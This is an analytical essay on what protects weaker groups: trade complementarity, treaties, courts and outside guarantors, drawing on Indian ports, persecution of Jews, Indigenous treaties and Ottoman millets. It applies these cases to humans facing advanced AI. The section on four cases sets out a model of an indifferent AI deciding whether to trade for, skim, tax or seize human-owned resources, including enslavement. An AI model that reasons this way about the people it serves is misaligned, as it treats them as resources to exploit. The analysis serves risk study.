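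In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) studied riots between Hindus and Muslims in South Asia. Muslims dominated the region's overseas trade from about the eighth century to the seventeenth. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported the world's largest textile market, which was closed to non-Muslims, so Hindus in the ports depended on Muslim traders to reach it. This is an example of complementarity, in which one group supplies something the other needs and cannot easily produce or seize.

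Jha sets three conditions for lasting peace between a local majority and a minority with ties elsewhere. The two groups must supply different things, so that they don't compete. The majority must be unable to seize or easily copy whatever makes the minority useful. There must also be a peaceful way to share the gains, because a small minority that grows rich is a tempting target, especially in hard times.

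The ports met all three conditions. Nobody could steal a network of contacts, and Hindus could not have afforded to build one as large as the Mecca trade's. Any Muslim could join the trade, so competition among Muslims kept prices down for everyone else. Muslims on inland routes were easier to replace, because local merchants could split a long journey into short stages and run each one themselves.

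Jha identified 59 towns that had been medieval ports. Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken the Muslim hold on the trade, these towns had around a fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots as other towns. About 10% of them had at least one riot, compared with about 40% of the others. The medieval ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed, both of which usually go with more violence.

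Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline to check whether Muslim traders had simply chosen friendlier towns. Ships needed sheltered inlets, and people living near an inlet had no obvious reason to be more tolerant. Towns that became ports because of their inlets seem to have been about as peaceful as other medieval ports, though this estimate is imprecise. The thirteen medieval ports that later silted up and lost their shipping also had fewer riots. Ports of the colonial period did not, so ordinary sea trade can't explain the difference.

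Jha argues that the peace outlasted the trade because of customs and organisations that had grown up around it. In Surat, for example, the leaders of the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, have long guided members' choice of occupation, and many Bohras work in trades that caste Hindus traditionally avoided. The community also pays for clinics that serve its neighbours. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, was a seat of Muslim government, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen probably competed for the same patrons. Rioting there in 2002 lasted 24 days and killed more than 324 people.

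Muslims ruled some of the ports for long periods, so they were not always the weaker party. But the ports' advantage in avoiding riots was larger where Muslim rule had been shorter, which suggests that local customs mattered most where the minority couldn't rely on the state. Most of the former ports still had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995. Their advantage shrank with time, but after 1950 they were still about half as prone to riots as similar towns.

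### Jewish communities in the Black Death

The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. Rumours spread that Jews had poisoned wells, and many towns killed or expelled them. But Jews worked as doctors, merchants and above all moneylenders, and a town whose economy had collapsed might need them even more. A worse outbreak could therefore make persecution more likely, because people were angrier, or less likely, because the town needed Jews' services more.

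Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, tested this on 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a known death rate. Of these, 58 persecuted their Jews during the plague. Persecution was less likely where more people died. A town with a death rate 18.5 percentage points higher than another's was about 17 percentage points less likely to attack or expel its Jews. In the simplest version of the estimate, a town that lost a fifth of its people had a 65% chance of persecution, and one that lost three-fifths had a 29% chance.

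Death rates had little to do with a town's size or trade links, so the pattern probably doesn't reflect some other difference between the towns. Jedwab and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out the quarter of towns with the most deaths. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because survivors in the worst-hit places were too few or too ill to organise an attack, as does the fact that mobs needed little organisation.

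Jedwab and colleagues also compared towns where Jews lent money with towns where there is no record of it. Each extra percentage point of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 1.4 points in the moneylending towns and by 0.6 points in the others. The researchers take this as evidence that Jews' economic role protected them. But the moneylending towns had a much higher risk to begin with. The estimates imply that at 40% mortality a moneylending town was nearly 30 points more likely to persecute its Jews, and that the gap closed only when about three-quarters of the population had died.

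Moneylending towns may have been more dangerous for other reasons. But although a lender is useful, killing the lender also gets rid of the debt, so borrowers can in effect seize the loan. By Jha's second condition, this makes loans a poor source of protection.

Strasbourg's council valued the city's Jews as merchants and lenders, but this protected them only while the council held power. The council at first refused to let anyone harm them, though members of the craft guilds saw them as competitors. In 1349 opponents overthrew the council, and the new government had the Jewish community destroyed. The city then cancelled the debts owed to the Jews and shared out their money.

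### When Protestants could lend money

The Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, so Jews did much of this lending. After the Reformation began in 1517, about half of Germany's cities came under Protestant rulers, who were more willing to allow it. Protestants also promoted schooling, which narrowed the Jews' lead in literacy. Christians in Protestant cities could now compete with Jewish lenders, while Jewish lenders in Catholic cities kept their advantage.

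Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, used the split between Catholic and Protestant cities to study what happens when a minority loses its special role. They recorded killings and expulsions of Jews, century by century, in 1,298 German cities. Before the Reformation, attacks were more common in the cities that stayed Catholic, but in the sixteenth century they became more common in the Protestant ones. The change was greatest where Jews had been moneylenders. Among cities that became Protestant, attacks rose four times as much in trading cities, where credit mattered most, as in others, according to BSE Focus' summary of the research, *Economic incentives and the geography of anti-Semitism*.

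Religion itself could instead explain the change, because Martin Luther wrote violently against Jews. Becker and Pascali looked separately at areas with Calvinist rulers, since John Calvin was less hostile to Jews than Luther but more accepting of lending at interest. If preaching had driven the change, the change should have been weaker in Calvinist areas, but it was stronger.

They have no records of who was lending in the decades just after the Reformation, so they infer the new competition from other evidence. A Prussian census of 1882 does show that Jews had a smaller share of banking in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones. Some Christians lent money before 1517 despite the ban, so the Jewish advantage was never absolute.

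Jha sees a similar process in Spain. Many Spanish Jews converted to Christianity before 1492, which gave the crown educated Christian administrators and so made it easier to expel the Jews who had not converted. In both countries, a group lost protection because other people could now do its work, even though it was as skilled as before. The Indian ports are the more hopeful case, since Hindus and Muslims went on living together fairly peacefully for centuries after one group had lost its special role. But the two groups still had roughly equal abilities and could find new ways to be useful to each other.

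### Four cases for an advanced AI

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to an advanced AI that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson asks when the AI would do better to trade for the zinc, take some of it or take all of it, weakening people's position one step at a time.

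In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity or computing power. The AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it as long as it would lose more from the punishment than from the purchase and expects people to carry out the punishment. They will do so only if punishing the theft harms them less than tolerating it.

Next, suppose the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Taking everything might, for example, bring the AI 10 units of zinc this year but only 2 a year afterwards, because people would leave. "Skimming" a smaller amount would bring it 6 every year. By taking everything, the AI gains 4 this year and loses 4 in each later year, so it will skim if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. In general, if *S* is the first year's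 gain from taking everything, *s* the yearly gain after that, *T* the yearly gain from skimming and *δ* the value of next year's zinc relative to this year's, the AI will skim when *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. This assumes that the rivals would treat people better and don't agree among themselves to do otherwise.

If a single AI has no rivals, people can't leave, but the same formula applies. After a seizure, the AI gains less each year because people have little reason to keep producing. A patient AI will therefore tax them instead, like Olson's stationary bandit. Thompson argues that even if it enslaved them, it would have a reason to keep them fed and healthy.

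He expects an advanced AI to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, but this doesn't follow. Such an AI would still be in a hurry if it expected its developer to replace it next month, or if it could grow quickly. If it could double its resources every year by investing them, zinc today would be worth twice as much to it as zinc next year. If it could grow any faster than that, it would do better in this example to take everything.

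In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, so there is little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's research on west central Africa before colonial rule, where dangerous middlemen paid producers for goods in advance. The AI will pay if the extra value it gets from trading, compared with ignoring people, justifies the wait. By Thompson's own payoffs, people do better here than under the patient monopolist because they are paid in full, though he calls this the bleakest case. The model leaves out the option of forcing people to work.

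All of these cases depend on people still producing something the AI wants and can't get more easily without them. Suppose that in the example above the AI could mine zinc itself once people were out of the way, and gain 7 a year by doing so. Taking everything would then bring 10 this year and 7 a year afterwards, while skimming would still bring only 6 a year, so taking everything would be the better choice however patient the AI was. The Tasmanian settlers were in much the same position.

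Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but might harm them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to cause less harm. But people could pay only with something the AI wanted, and he has assumed that it wants nothing they have.

### Why working horses disappeared

Thompson thinks people would keep producing something of value because of comparative advantage, an argument Salib and Goldstein also use. The argument shows that an AI would buy human work at some price, but that price might be too low for anyone to live on.

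Working horses are the usual counterexample. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), notes that Britain had more than three million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. There was always some wage low enough to keep every horse employed, but it no longer covered their feed. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but if a machine could do a day's carting for £1, a horse that cost £2 a day to keep was not worth keeping.

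People have some advantages over horses. They can learn new jobs, and they can own property, which some might live on alone. They can also keep working for one another, whatever an AI would pay them. Horses couldn't fall back on trading with each other, because people owned the pastures. A village that grows its own food can do without an outside employer, but it still needs land, water and energy, and an AI that wanted these might outbid the villagers for them or simply take them.

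### Whether people would be like ants

In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that the main reason people don't trade with ants is that nobody can explain to an ant what to do or what it will get in return. Ants could otherwise do many useful things for people, such as cleaning places that are hard to reach or driving other insects off crops. An advanced AI could explain a job to a person in plain language, so the common argument that it would no more trade with people than people trade with ants understates how likely trade is.

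She is right that a huge difference in ability doesn't by itself rule out trade. But trade requires more than communication. People gave orders to horses for thousands of years and still replaced them once machines were cheaper. An AI might likewise prefer a small robot to a human worker who needs sleep and has to be checked for mistakes. Talking to people would also be slow for an AI that thinks much faster than they do. If supervising a job took more of its time than doing the job, it would have no reason to give the job to a person, even one who worked for free.

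Grace's argument is strongest while AI still has few robots and depends on people to build and repair things. How long that lasts depends on how quickly machines learn physical work and whether people keep building machines to replace themselves.

### The intelligence curse

People could stop being useful to governments and employers long before any AI held power of its own. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens. A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If most of its income comes from oil, it can neglect them and still pay its army. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on both states and companies, because they would earn increasingly more from AI and less from people. Kulveit and colleagues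 have a similar concern about states funded by AI profits. The stronger party here could be a small group of humans who own the AI.

Their main remedy is to keep people useful. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and they want many people to control it. This could delay the problem, but it would solve it only if a person working with AI kept producing more than the AI alone, after subtracting the person's pay.

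One reply is that oil does not always have this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers, such as Michael Ross, still think oil helps dictators stay in power. Norway is the best-known exception to the curse. It had been a democracy for generations when companies struck oil there in 1969, and its voters made sure the money paid for pensions and public services. As in Jha's ports, people had built institutions while they were still needed, and those institutions kept protecting them after conditions changed.

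But Norway's government never stopped needing Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. If it had tried to keep the oil money from them, they could have brought the country to a halt by going on strike. A strike would be no threat to a government that had AI do those jobs.

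## Treaties and the courts that enforce them

A group that can neither fight nor go on strike may still have treaty rights, which are rights under a written agreement between the group and a state. The United States, Canada and New Zealand broke many such agreements with Indigenous peoples, but after a century or more their own courts began to enforce some of them.

By then tribes had lost most of their land. *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) compared the areas where tribes once lived in the contiguous United States with the land that federal or state authorities recognise as tribal today. The total fell by 93.9%, from about 7 million square kilometres to 427,000. Several tribes often shared an area, and counting each area once for every tribe that lived there gives a fall of 98.9%. Of the tribes in the historical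 record, 42.1% have no recognised land. The others have on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them have 0.4% or less.

These figures are rough. A whole county counted as tribal if a tribe had any territory in it, which inflates the historical area, while gaps in the old records reduce it. Today's total also includes large parts of Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. But no reasonable correction would show that treaties protected most of what Native nations had. The United States acquired much of the land by treaty, and courts later enforced what the Native nations had held back: reservations, hunting and fishing rights, and some self-government.

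### What makes a treaty enforceable

In the 1780s the United States made treaties because it could not afford wars. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, a chapter of *Becoming Nations Again*, describes a government with no standing army and so little cash that in June 1786 Congress borrowed $16 to pay a visiting Native delegation. George Washington thought it cheaper to buy land than to fight for it. But settlers ignored the treaties, and several states encouraged the settlers. The Kentucky militia killed a Shawnee chief who came out peacefully to meet them, carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that protected his land.

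The Constitution of 1788 was partly a response to this. It made treaties "the supreme law of the land", alongside federal statutes, and barred the states from making treaties. Its framers wanted to stop the states from provoking wars that the whole country would have to pay for. Tribes' lawyers still rely on the clause that made treaties supreme law, though the danger of war has passed.

The US State Department recognises 375 treaties with Native nations, seven of them from the British period, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *American Indian Treaties Portal* (2025). Spirling's count of about 600 includes other kinds of agreement. *The Scope of Treaties*, a legal survey, describes the treaties' terms. Native nations gave up land in return for lump sums, yearly payments, and services such as blacksmiths, millers and teachers. Some kept the right to hunt or fish on land they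 had sold. In 1828 the United States promised one group of Cherokees a permanent home that no state or territory would ever surround or govern. Until 1849 no treaty limited a tribe's power over its internal affairs. But in 1861 the Arapaho and Cheyenne signed a treaty that let the president, with Congress's approval, change any earlier promise to them.

American judges read a treaty as its Native signatories would have understood it, and they resolve ambiguous wording in the tribe's favour. The United States usually drafted the text in English and often supplied the interpreter, so it was better able to make the meaning clear. Judges also assume that a tribe kept every right it did not give up.

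None of this helps a group that can't get into court. From 1863 to 1946, tribes generally needed a special act of Congress before they could sue the United States for money owed under a treaty. In Canada, from 1927 to 1951, it was a crime to raise money for a First Nation's legal claim without the government's permission.

The three countries differ most in who can override a treaty.

| | United States | Canada | New Zealand |
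|---|---|---|---|
| Where the treaty gets its legal force | The Constitution, which makes treaties federal law | The Constitution, since 1982 | Mostly from acts of Parliament that mention the Treaty |
| How judges read it | As the tribe would have understood it, with doubts resolved in its favour | By looking for what both sides intended, with doubts resolved for the Indigenous side | Through "principles" drawn from two texts that differ |
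| Who can override it | Congress, if it makes its intention clear | Governments, but only for reasons that a court accepts | Parliament, by an ordinary majority |

### A ruling that nobody enforced

George Washington's government tried to enforce some of its treaties and failed. In 1790 it guaranteed the Creek Confederacy a large territory in the south-east, which Americans could not enter without a passport. Settlers moved in anyway, Georgia gave no help, and there were too few federal troops to keep people out. By the 1830s the federal government was much stronger, but it no longer wanted to stop the settlers.

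Georgia had by then extended its laws over the Cherokee Nation, whose lands the United States had guaranteed by treaty. The Cherokees asked the Supreme Court to stop this. In 1831 Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that they could not bring the case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, could appeal because he was an American citizen. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

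Georgia kept Worcester in prison. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokees to move west, did nothing to help, and the court had no means to make Georgia obey. Then, in November 1832, South Carolina declared that federal tariffs did not apply within its borders. Jackson now needed to defend federal authority and keep Georgia from siding with South Carolina, so his allies helped arrange a pardon. Worcester dropped his case and Georgia released him in January 1833, but the Cherokees gained nothing.

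In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land in the east. Chief John Ross sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. Under this treaty, soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokees to leave in 1838, and by the usual estimate some 4,000 died. The Cherokees had clear earlier treaties and a judgment in their favour from an independent court, and still lost nearly everything they had in the east.

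### Congress claims the power to cancel

For most of the following century, even the courts' rulings gave tribes little help. In 1867 the Kiowas and Comanches had signed a treaty that required three-quarters of their adult men to agree before they could lose any more of their reservation. In 1900 Congress approved a sale without enough valid signatures. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued, arguing that this broke the treaty.

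In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe whenever it chose, and that judges must presume Congress had acted in good faith. By then settlers had taken up most of the land the Kiowas were trying to keep, more than two million acres. Congress can also override treaties with foreign states, but those states can retaliate, which the Kiowas could not do.

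Congress can still break a treaty, but the courts now require it to say so clearly and normally to pay for any land it takes. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which Congress had taken in 1877 in breach of a treaty. The award was $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus 5% interest a year, for a total of more than $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, and the unclaimed fund has grown to well over $1 billion.

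### Half the fish

The tribes around Puget Sound, in what is now Washington State, gave up most of their land in the mid-1850s but kept the right to fish in their usual places "in common with" American citizens. A century later, commercial fleets were catching most of the salmon before the fish reached the rivers, and state police were arresting Native people who fished there. Tribes took around 5% of the catch.

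In 1970 the federal government sued Washington State on the tribes' behalf. The state argued that the treaties gave Native people only the same chance to fish as anyone else. Judge George Boldt considered how the tribes would have understood the promise. The American negotiators had explained it in Chinook Jargon, a trading language of a few hundred words. The tribes lived on salmon and probably would not have agreed to compete for it on the newcomers' terms. In 1974 he ruled that "in common with" meant sharing equally, so the tribes could take up to half of the harvestable fish.

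Non-Native fishermen defied the ruling, and state courts forbade the fisheries department to carry it out. Boldt took over management of the fishery himself, with the backing of federal agencies. The Supreme Court upheld the main part of his decision in 1979, and within a few years tribes were catching about half the fish. The wording of the treaties had not changed, and the tribes were still a small minority. The main difference from 1832 was that the federal government was now willing to act against a state.

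### McGirt and its narrowing

Before the United States forced the Creeks out of the south-east in the 1830s, it promised them that no state would ever govern their new country in the west. That country became part of the state of Oklahoma in 1907, after Congress had broken up most of the tribe's land into private plots. Oklahoma then prosecuted crimes there as if the reservation no longer existed.

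In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), a Native man convicted in a state court argued that Oklahoma had no right to try him, because he had committed his crimes on the Creek reservation. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. Congress had taken away much of the land and many of the tribe's powers, but it had never abolished the reservation. Only Congress could do that, however long Oklahoma had ignored the boundary. Oklahoma's courts then applied the same reasoning to other tribes, until the recognised reservations covered more than 40% of the state and held about 1.8 million people, most of them not Native.

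Nobody lost a house or a farm, because the case was about criminal prosecution rather than land ownership. In *Oklahoma v. Castro-Huerta* (2022), the Supreme Court limited the earlier ruling's effect by holding, again by five to four, that states can prosecute non-Native people for crimes against Native people on reservations. Most lawyers had thought since *Worcester* that states could not do this unless Congress allowed it. The treaties had not changed between the two rulings, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. A right that depends on one vote in a court of nine is better than none, but its holders can't plan around it with much confidence.

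### Two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

In 1840 representatives of the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with more than 500 Māori chiefs, nearly all of whom signed the Māori version. The English version said the chiefs gave up "sovereignty", but in the Māori version they gave up *kāwanatanga*, or government, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their lands, villages and treasures. Many of the chiefs probably thought they were letting the Crown govern its own settlers.

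The difference between the Treaty's two versions helped Māori little while the Crown ignored both. The Crown invaded and confiscated Māori districts in the 1860s, and in 1877 a New Zealand judge called the Treaty "a simple nullity". Māori lost much of their other land through purchases and the Native Land Court. Māori-owned land now makes up about 5% of the country.

Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints that the Crown had breached the Treaty's principles. At first the Tribunal could consider only new breaches, but ten years later Parliament let it consider breaches going back to 1840. It investigates complaints and makes recommendations, which the government can ignore except in a few cases. Parliament never defined the principles, but the McGuinness Institute's *Principles of the Treaty of Waitangi Bill* (2026) explains that they help reconcile the Treaty's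 two texts and apply them to present-day questions.

The Treaty of Waitangi gained legal force through ordinary statutes. In 1986 Parliament let the government transfer public land to state-owned companies, but barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with the Treaty's principles. The New Zealand Māori Council sued, and in 1987 judges stopped the transfers until the government had found a way to protect Māori claims to the land. Parliament put similar clauses in many later laws. These clauses give Māori grounds to sue, but Parliament can repeal them.

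The New Zealand government also began to settle historical claims. In 1995 the Waikato-Tainui tribes, who had lost about 1.2 million acres to confiscation, received an apology along with land and money worth NZ$170 million. One estimate put their loss at about $12 billion, so the settlement would have covered 1.4% of it. All the settlements together come to around $3 billion, roughly what the government spends in a week, but they have given many tribes enough capital to build substantial businesses.

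### New Zealand's Treaty since 2024

The coalition that took office in 2023 tried to change the Treaty's place in the law in two ways. ACT, a small free-market party, wanted Parliament to define the Treaty's principles itself, starting with the government's "full power to govern". Its Treaty Principles Bill drew hundreds of thousands of submissions and a march of 42,000 people to Parliament, according to RNZ's *Celebrations at defeat of divisive Treaty Principles Bill* (2025). ACT's partners had promised to support the bill only at its first reading. Parliament rejected it by 112 votes to 11 on 10 April 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *A Treaty Principles Bill*.

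The other change went ahead more quietly. National, the largest party in the coalition, had agreed with New Zealand First, the smallest, to review the laws with clauses that mention the principles. In February 2026 the Cabinet decided to repeal some of these clauses and weaken others, so that the affected laws would at most require officials to "take into account" the Treaty. The Spinoff's *Treaty clauses to be weakened, repealed despite officials warning of significant risks* reports that the Cabinet did not announce the decision and that officials had warned of significant risks.

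The justice minister, Paul Goldsmith, defended the changes in the National Party's *Ensuring Treaty references are consistent* (2026). Some laws required officials to "honour" the principles, others to "give effect to" them or "have regard to" them, and he wanted consistent wording to make the law predictable. His complaint about the drafting is fair, but Parliament could have made the wording consistent at any strength, and the Cabinet chose a weak phrase as the maximum.

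In July the Waitangi Tribunal (2026) found that the Cabinet had breached the Treaty's principles by acting on a flawed rationale, without evidence or proper consultation with Māori, and by putting its coalition agreement ahead of informed policy. The Tribunal recommended an immediate pause. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Mad End-of-Term Tiriti Dash* that by September there were three new bills targeting Treaty references. New Zealand First had also proposed abolishing the Tribunal itself (Otago Daily Times, *New Zealand First announces plan to abolish Waitangi Tribunal*), and ACT wanted to close it once it had finished with historical claims.

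The Tribunal's critics consider it biased. Farrar (2026), in *ACT's Waitangi Tribunal policy*, could find only one contemporary claim in which it had sided with the government, and concluded that the Crown loses at least 99% of the time. But his percentage is based on all 1,070 claims lodged, many of which the Tribunal has never decided.

Settlements continued during these disputes. The act settling the Whanganui tribes' claims became law on 10 September 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page on the bill. New Zealand governments have found it easier to pay for past breaches than to accept limits on their future actions. The November election left the coalition short of a majority, and Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) reported that it would have to negotiate with the centrist Opportunity Party.

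### A promise to share growth

In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior gave up their territories under the two Robinson Treaties in return for the Crown's promise of a yearly payment forever. The payment began at $1.70 a person under the Huron treaty and $1.60 under the Superior treaty, according to Law360's *SCC's 9-0 judgment on interpreting historic treaties a big win*. It would rise if the land earned enough for the Crown to pay more without a loss, but it would not exceed £1, or $4, unless the Crown chose to pay more.

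The payment reached $4 in 1875 and stayed there for almost 150 years, while companies mined and logged the land. If it had grown by 3% a year, it would have reached 4 × 1.03¹⁴⁹, or about $327, by 2024. One payment a year over that period would have totaled about $11,100, compared with the $600 the Crown actually paid. With 3% interest on each year's shortfall, the missing $10,500 becomes about $38,000. The 3% is only an illustration, since the treaties tied increases to what the land earned, not to a fixed rate.

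The Anishinaabe sued, one group in 2001 and the other in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, neither Canada nor Ontario denied breaking the promise, but they disagreed with the Anishinaabe about what it required. The trial judge had held that the Crown owed a fair share of its revenue from the land. In *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held the Crown to a weaker duty. The Crown must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase and, if it can, decide honourably whether to pay one and how much. Courts can review that decision.

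Canada and Ontario had already settled with the Huron group in 2023 for $10 billion, each paying half. The court ordered them to negotiate with the Superior group within a fixed time, and to set the compensation themselves if the talks failed. That left the first decision to a party that had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'", in the judgment's words, as quoted by the legal scholar Nigel Bankes.

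The promise failed for so long partly because it gave no formula or review date and let the side that paid decide whether to pay more. Two of New Zealand's settlements avoid this. Waikato-Tainui is entitled to about 17%, and Ngāi Tahu in the South Island to about 16%, of whatever the government spends on all settlements beyond a total of $1 billion in 1994 money. The parties have argued over the sums, but the tribes have received hundreds of millions of dollars under these clauses. People who want a share of the wealth that AI creates would do better with a percentage and access to the accounts than with a promise to be generous later.

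### Why old promises revived

A surviving treaty text clearly helped. In 1851 and 1852, American negotiators signed 18 treaties with Native nations in California, but the Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret until 1905. Those nations had given up their land and had nothing a court could enforce. But a treaty text isn't always necessary. Australia never made treaties with Aboriginal peoples, yet in 1992 its High Court recognised their title to some land on the basis of their own customs.

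The group also had to survive, with leaders who remembered the terms and could bring a case. Some tribes without recognised land still exist as communities, but many have no government that an American court will accept as the successor to the one that signed the treaty.

Independent courts mattered too, but they had existed all along. Marshall's court was independent in 1832, yet its ruling was ignored, and an independent court decided against Lone Wolf in 1903. In the 1960s and 1970s, more of the majority came to want the government to keep its word, partly because of protests by the weaker groups themselves. Native activists in Washington State fished in defiance of the police until the arrests became national news, and in 1975 thousands of Māori joined a march down the length of the North Island to protest the loss of their land.

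By the 1970s the United States also had nothing to fear from any tribe, and it could honour what was left of the treaties without giving up much. Courts have been less generous when a claim threatened to be disruptive. The Oneidas, one of the Haudenosaunee nations, bought back some of their old reservation in New York State and argued that this land was again under their own government and free of local taxes. In 2005 the Supreme Court rejected the argument because too much time had passed, though the tribe had been trying to recover its land for much of that time, and because too many other people had come to rely on things as they were.

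The United States kept some of its treaty promises at first because it was weak, and again much later because it was so secure that it gave up little by keeping them. Weaker groups suffered most of their losses in the long period between. The evidence for this pattern comes from three democracies that share a legal tradition and whose judges read one another's rulings, so it is closer to one case than to three.

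### Who would be the court?

People could sign agreements with advanced AIs, or write people's rights into the laws that AIs follow. The agreements would need a court and someone to carry out its rulings.

In the successful cases, one part of the stronger party enforced the right against another part. Federal judges and agencies made Washington State share the salmon, and the federal government had no fishing fleet to protect. Something similar might work with several AIs, if some of them were able and willing to hold others to an agreement with people. A single dominant AI would be judging its own case. The nearest parallel is a tribe suing the United States in federal court. Tribes that did this have usually won money at best, under rules that Congress can change.

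An AI might also respect a court because it needed the court for its own disputes. Salib and Goldstein rely on something like this when they propose that AIs and people trade under ordinary contract law. If AIs used the same courts as people to settle contract disputes with one another, they would have a reason to keep those courts working. But they might prefer a faster system of their own, and copies of the same AI might trust each other without any court.

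Even a shared court might not be enough to protect people. In 1832 Americans depended on the federal courts to uphold their contracts and land titles, and they kept relying on them after Georgia defied the ruling for the Cherokees. They did not see Georgia's defiance as a sign that their own rights were in danger. Shared courts would protect people only if AIs saw a broken promise to people as a threat to the promises AIs make to each other.

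Shared property law does not always favour the weaker owner, though *The case for AI property rights* assumes it does when it argues that AIs with property would not want to undermine the law. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), Marshall held that tribes could not sell their land to private buyers, because they had only a right to occupy it and full ownership had passed to the Europeans who "discovered" the continent. He called this an extravagant claim, but most Americans' property depended on it, and he wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". If AIs came to own things that they or their makers had taken from people, the law that protected their property would also protect the taking.

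## Self-government for minorities, and outside guarantors

A tribe that sues over a treaty in an American court depends on judges the stronger party appoints. Some minorities have had another kind of protection, in which they ran part of their own affairs and someone other than the ruling majority had a stake in keeping it that way. That someone may be an outside guarantor, a third power or body that has promised to uphold an agreement between a weaker and a stronger party. But many rulers have granted self-government without a guarantor because it saved them trouble.

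### Ottoman religious communities

The Ottoman Empire ruled millions of Christians and Jews, and for centuries it left much of their daily life to their own clergy. Church and rabbinical courts handled marriage, divorce and often inheritance. The communities also ran their own schools and helped collect their own taxes. Historians call these communities *millets*, though the arrangements varied from place to place and became a uniform system only in the nineteenth century.

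These communities were not equal to Muslims under the law. Non-Muslim men paid a special poll tax. Islamic courts heard disputes between Muslims and non-Muslims, and generally refused a Christian's or Jew's testimony against a Muslim. Non-Muslims needed permission to build a church or synagogue, and the law usually barred them from carrying arms.

The sultans gave up very little by delegating. They didn't need officials to register Christian marriages or divide Christian estates, and religious leaders paid for their appointments and answered for their followers' loyalty. The sultan could dismiss them at will. The historian Steven Runciman counted 61 changes in the office of Orthodox patriarch between 1595 and 1695. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, the sultan had Patriarch Gregory V hanged, although Gregory had condemned the revolt.

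By the nineteenth century, France had long claimed a right to protect Catholics in the Ottoman Empire, and Russia had made the same claim for Orthodox Christians. In 1860, after Druze fighters had massacred Christians in Mount Lebanon, France landed about 6,000 troops. The Ottomans and five European powers then agreed that a Christian from outside Lebanon would govern the district. This arrangement lasted until the First World War, when the Ottomans were fighting several of the guarantors and no longer had a reason to avoid offending them.

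In the Treaty of Berlin of 1878, the Ottomans promised to protect Armenians and the European powers promised to supervise, but no power was willing to fight over it. Massacres in the mid-1890s killed at least 100,000 Armenians, and in the genocide that began in 1915 the Ottoman government killed around a million. The foreign promises may have made things worse by leading Ottoman leaders to see Armenians as allies of Russia.

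### Four settlements with a guarantor

| | Åland | South Tyrol | Minority treaties in eastern Europe | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main terms | A local parliament, Swedish-language schools, local ownership of land | German-language schools, equal status for German, self-government | Legal equality, use of minority languages, some public money for schools | Its own laws, courts, currency and civil liberties |
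| Guarantor | The League of Nations, with Sweden as a party to the agreement | Austria, as a party to the agreement | The Council of the League of Nations | Britain, as a party to the agreement |
| Duration | Since 1921 | Since 1946, though Italy took until 1992 to carry it out | From 1919 until the League's collapse | Fifty years promised from 1997 |
| Outcome | Still in force | Still in force | Little protection in most places | Most political freedom lost since 2020, much economic autonomy kept |

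### Åland

Åland's people spoke Swedish, and when Finland left the Russian Empire in 1917 they wanted to join Sweden. The League of Nations, the international body set up after the First World War, sent a commission, which heard their claim that they were entitled to vote on this. In 1921 the League's Council gave the islands to Finland, on conditions. *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2025) recounts that Finland had to protect Swedish in the schools, keep land in islanders' hands, limit newcomers' voting rights and appoint a governor whom the islanders trusted. If Finland broke these terms, Åland's parliament could complain to the Council.

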